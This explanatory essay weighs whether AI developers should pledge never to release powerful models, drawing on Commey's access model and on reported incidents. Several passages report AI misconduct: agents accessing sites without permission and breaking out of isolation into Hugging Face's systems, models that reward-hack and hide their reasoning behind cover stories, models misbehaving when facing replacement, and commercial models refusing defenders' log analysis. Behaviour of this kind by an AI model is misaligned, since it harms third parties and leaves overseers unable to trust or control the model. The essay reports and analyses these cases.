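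Later that month, however, OpenAI held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer can therefore reject its own model without having promised anything. But OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission, and it might be less strict under less scrutiny. Giving an outside tester the final say would relieve most of the same pressure as a promise never to release, and would still allow a release once the safeguards worked.

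The last argument is that withholding a model gives defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. Time is useful when most of the reported flaws are unpatched, as they were in late May. But this justifies never releasing a model only if the delay holds up attackers more than defenders and defenders keep gaining from it indefinitely.

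### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey built a mathematical model of whether a developer should promise never to release an AI model. Its premise is that withholding a model delays only those who can't get the same capability another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't do any of these things.

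In the model, the search for a substitute has the same chance of success each month, however long it has already lasted. If the average search takes *m* months, the probability of finding a substitute within *t* months is 1 − e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718.

Suppose sophisticated adversaries take six months on average to get access without a release, and defenders take eighteen. After a year, the probability of having access is 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%, for an adversary and 1 − e^(−2/3), or 48.7%, for a defender. An immediate release would have given everyone access, so it would have raised the probability by 13.5 percentage points for an adversary and 51.3 for a defender.

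| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 6 months | 86.5% | 13.5 percentage points |
| Defenders | 18 months | 48.7% | 51.3 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | So long that few ever succeed | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

In this example, release adds almost four times as much access for defenders as for sophisticated adversaries. The six and eighteen months are only illustrative, and they produce a wider gap than Commey's baseline, in which adversaries take about 13 months and defenders about 17. With those averages, release adds roughly 39 points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. The averages are also assumptions, and nobody has measured how long either group takes.

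"Release" here means publishing the weights. Commey counts a hosted service as controlled access, so the results apply most directly to a promise never to publish weights. They don't settle whether Anthropic should have launched Fable 5, which is a hosted service.

### Why release may still do more harm

The most serious reason to withhold the model anyway is the risk from opportunistic attackers (the third row of the table), such as small-time criminals with little skill or money. There may be a great many of them, and because they have few other ways to get a powerful model, a release gives them nearly the whole capability at once.

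The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides. In the example above, release would add more for adversaries if the model were about four times as useful to them as to defenders. The result can also reverse if defenders would find a substitute sooner than adversaries. In one of Commey's cases, defenders find a substitute in eight months on average and adversaries take five years, so release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

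Access to a model also does not protect anyone by itself. Someone has to test each patch and users have to install it, and generating possible attacks often takes less work than checking every patch. If a release turns out to be a mistake, nobody can recall the weights.

Commey combines these considerations in a fuller model, which scores four policies by their benefits minus their harms. The table shows each policy's score under the baseline assumptions and how often it scored highest when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of other assumptions.

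| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access with no end date | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public weights | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Public weights at once, with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Public weights at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. The more useful finding is that controlled access comes first when misuse would be severe and adversaries would be slow to find a substitute.

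A model that could help design biological weapons might meet both conditions. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 AI Futures Project blog post, suggests that attackers have a bigger natural advantage in biology than in hacking, but that refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology. If that's right, the best candidate for an indefinite promise is never to publish such a model's weights. The public could still use a hosted version that refuses the dangerous requests.

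Commey also calculates how likely a head start is to succeed, meaning that selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The baseline assumes that these defenders take about five months on average. If adversaries take six, as in the example, the chances are:

| Length of head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Two months | 29% |
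| One year | 55% |
| No end | 56% |

On these assumptions, a two-month head start is short, but extending it beyond a year adds almost nothing. Extra time helps even less when defenders are much slower than adversaries. If defenders take two years and adversaries three months, even a permanent head start succeeds only 11% of the time. The need to give defenders time is therefore a good argument for a long delay with an end date, but a poor argument for never releasing the model.

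The calculation has a large gap for this question because Commey assumes that a developer can commit itself to whatever policy it announces, which real developers have found hard to do.

### The case against "never"

A developer that promises never to release a model assumes that no future safeguard will be good enough. Judging by the record since June, that assumption seems unlikely to hold for any particular model. Anthropic has already made Fable's classifiers more precise, and a withheld model doesn't become more capable while its developer improves the defences around it. The danger also falls over time as maintainers fix flaws that the model could have exploited.

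The argument is weaker for a promise about whichever models are most capable at the time, because those keep improving too. Safeguards can get better every month and still not be good enough for the newest model, which is why Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November.

Rivals also catch up within months, so a promise never to release a model would long outlast the developer's lead. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Downloadable models could also be much cheaper to use. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

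Withholding may still do some good after a rival publishes an equally capable model, because people can't always run what they can download. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. A lone criminal would have to wait for a cheaper version or find a company willing to host it. The hardware requirement would barely hinder sophisticated adversaries. Commey concludes that if a hostile state already has a substitute, withholding the model deprives defenders of its help without taking anything from the state.

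The public also loses whatever good the model could have done. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a strong reason to build powerful AI, but it doesn't mean everyone must be able to use every model. A drug company can work with a restricted model, and developers can publish what a withheld one produces. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mathematicians can use that result without using the model, though Anthropic decided which problem to give it.

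Defenders have more trouble when someone else decides which problems a model can be used for. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model that they ran themselves. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but the case shows that defenders can lose AI help in investigating an attack when every strong model is either withheld or heavily guarded.

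### The employees who doubt that safeguards will be enough

Some people inside the leading companies now question the assumption that safeguards will catch up. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

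These employees are worried about what a model might do of its own accord, whereas Anthropic's main concern about Claude Mythos Preview in April was what users would do with it. Developers now train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and more capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety limits. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

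If the sources are right, the approach used to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 may not work for these models, because classifiers that block users' hacking requests do little to restrain a model that deceives its own developer.

One option under debate is for developers to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. That would keep the models away from criminals, but they would still run where staff have found them hard to control. Some people would also let outsiders benefit through narrower products for business, science or mathematics, much as Anthropic does with Claude Security. Such products limit what customers can do with the model, but the company still has to run it. The most drastic option is to stop training new models. Only this would stop the companies from creating more capable models of this kind, though rivals could carry on.

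The account deserves some caution because the sources are anonymous, Mills gives no figure for "many", and some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed. One version of the headline, which calls the models "too powerful to ever release", therefore goes further than the reporting. But the two companies' recent delays fit the account reasonably well.

Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it might hold back "even when it costs us". In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the account or promised to withhold any model permanently.

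### The risks that remain inside the company

In its reply, Anthropic identified the main weakness of a promise that covers only release, which is that an unreleased model can still do harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Commey, OpenAI's later investigation found that IM1, a research model used only internally, was mainly responsible. A promise never to release IM1 would therefore not have protected Hugging Face.

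OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incident is weaker evidence about ordinary internal use. The incident still led the company to change how it handles unreleased models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' written reasoning. This monitoring will help less if models have learned to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before Mills's article, describes separate protections for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

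The risk of theft is a less convincing objection to an indefinite promise, because a developer has to protect a model's weights whether or not it sells access, and selling access adds the risk of distillation. Still, keeping weights secure indefinitely is difficult, and weight security was one reason for Anthropic's training delay in November.

Concentration of power is a more serious problem, and *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how withholding a model could make it worse. A company uses an unreleased model to automate its research and build a more capable successor, then repeats the process with the successor. Anthropic's internal use of Model 2 shows that the first step is already normal practice. If the first model has harmful goals or serves only a few people, it can pass that on to the successor before the public has used either model. By the time anyone debates releasing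 the successor, the company has already made the important decision. Outsiders also know less and less about what AI can do, so a sudden release after a long delay may catch them unprepared.

The post therefore recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The author acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, and that public access lets other developers speed up their own AI research, which the author calls "plausibly the biggest downside". The author still thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That standard for release seems too low, because criminals could do enormous damage to hospitals and banks without causing a global catastrophe, and in April nearly all the flaws the model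 had found were still unpatched.

The argument is much stronger as a reason to restrict internal use too. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block training, internal use and commercial release when the risk to the public is unacceptable. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland supports both ideas but wants a longer wait. His group estimates, with some uncertainty, that the proposed wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Such rules would address a danger that a promise about release does not, and they would also bind rivals.

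### Keeping the weights of a withheld model

A developer could nearly guarantee that a model is never released by deleting every copy of it. Anthropic, however, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it puts into significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mythos Preview and Model 2 should both qualify, since Anthropic's staff used them heavily.

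Anthropic's reasons were that some users value a particular model even after a better one replaces it, and that researchers can still learn from old models. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thought it possible that models have preferences that matter morally. It said it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". These reasons had little to do with withheld models.

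The commitment keeps a later release possible without obliging Anthropic to make one. Mythos Preview might be harmless in a few years, once maintainers have fixed the flaws it can find and public models have overtaken it. Researchers could then study the model that caused so much concern in 2026. Until then, someone could steal the stored weights, or Anthropic could start using the model internally again. Deleting the weights would end both risks, but it would be permanent, and it would add little safety because others will probably match the model within a year.
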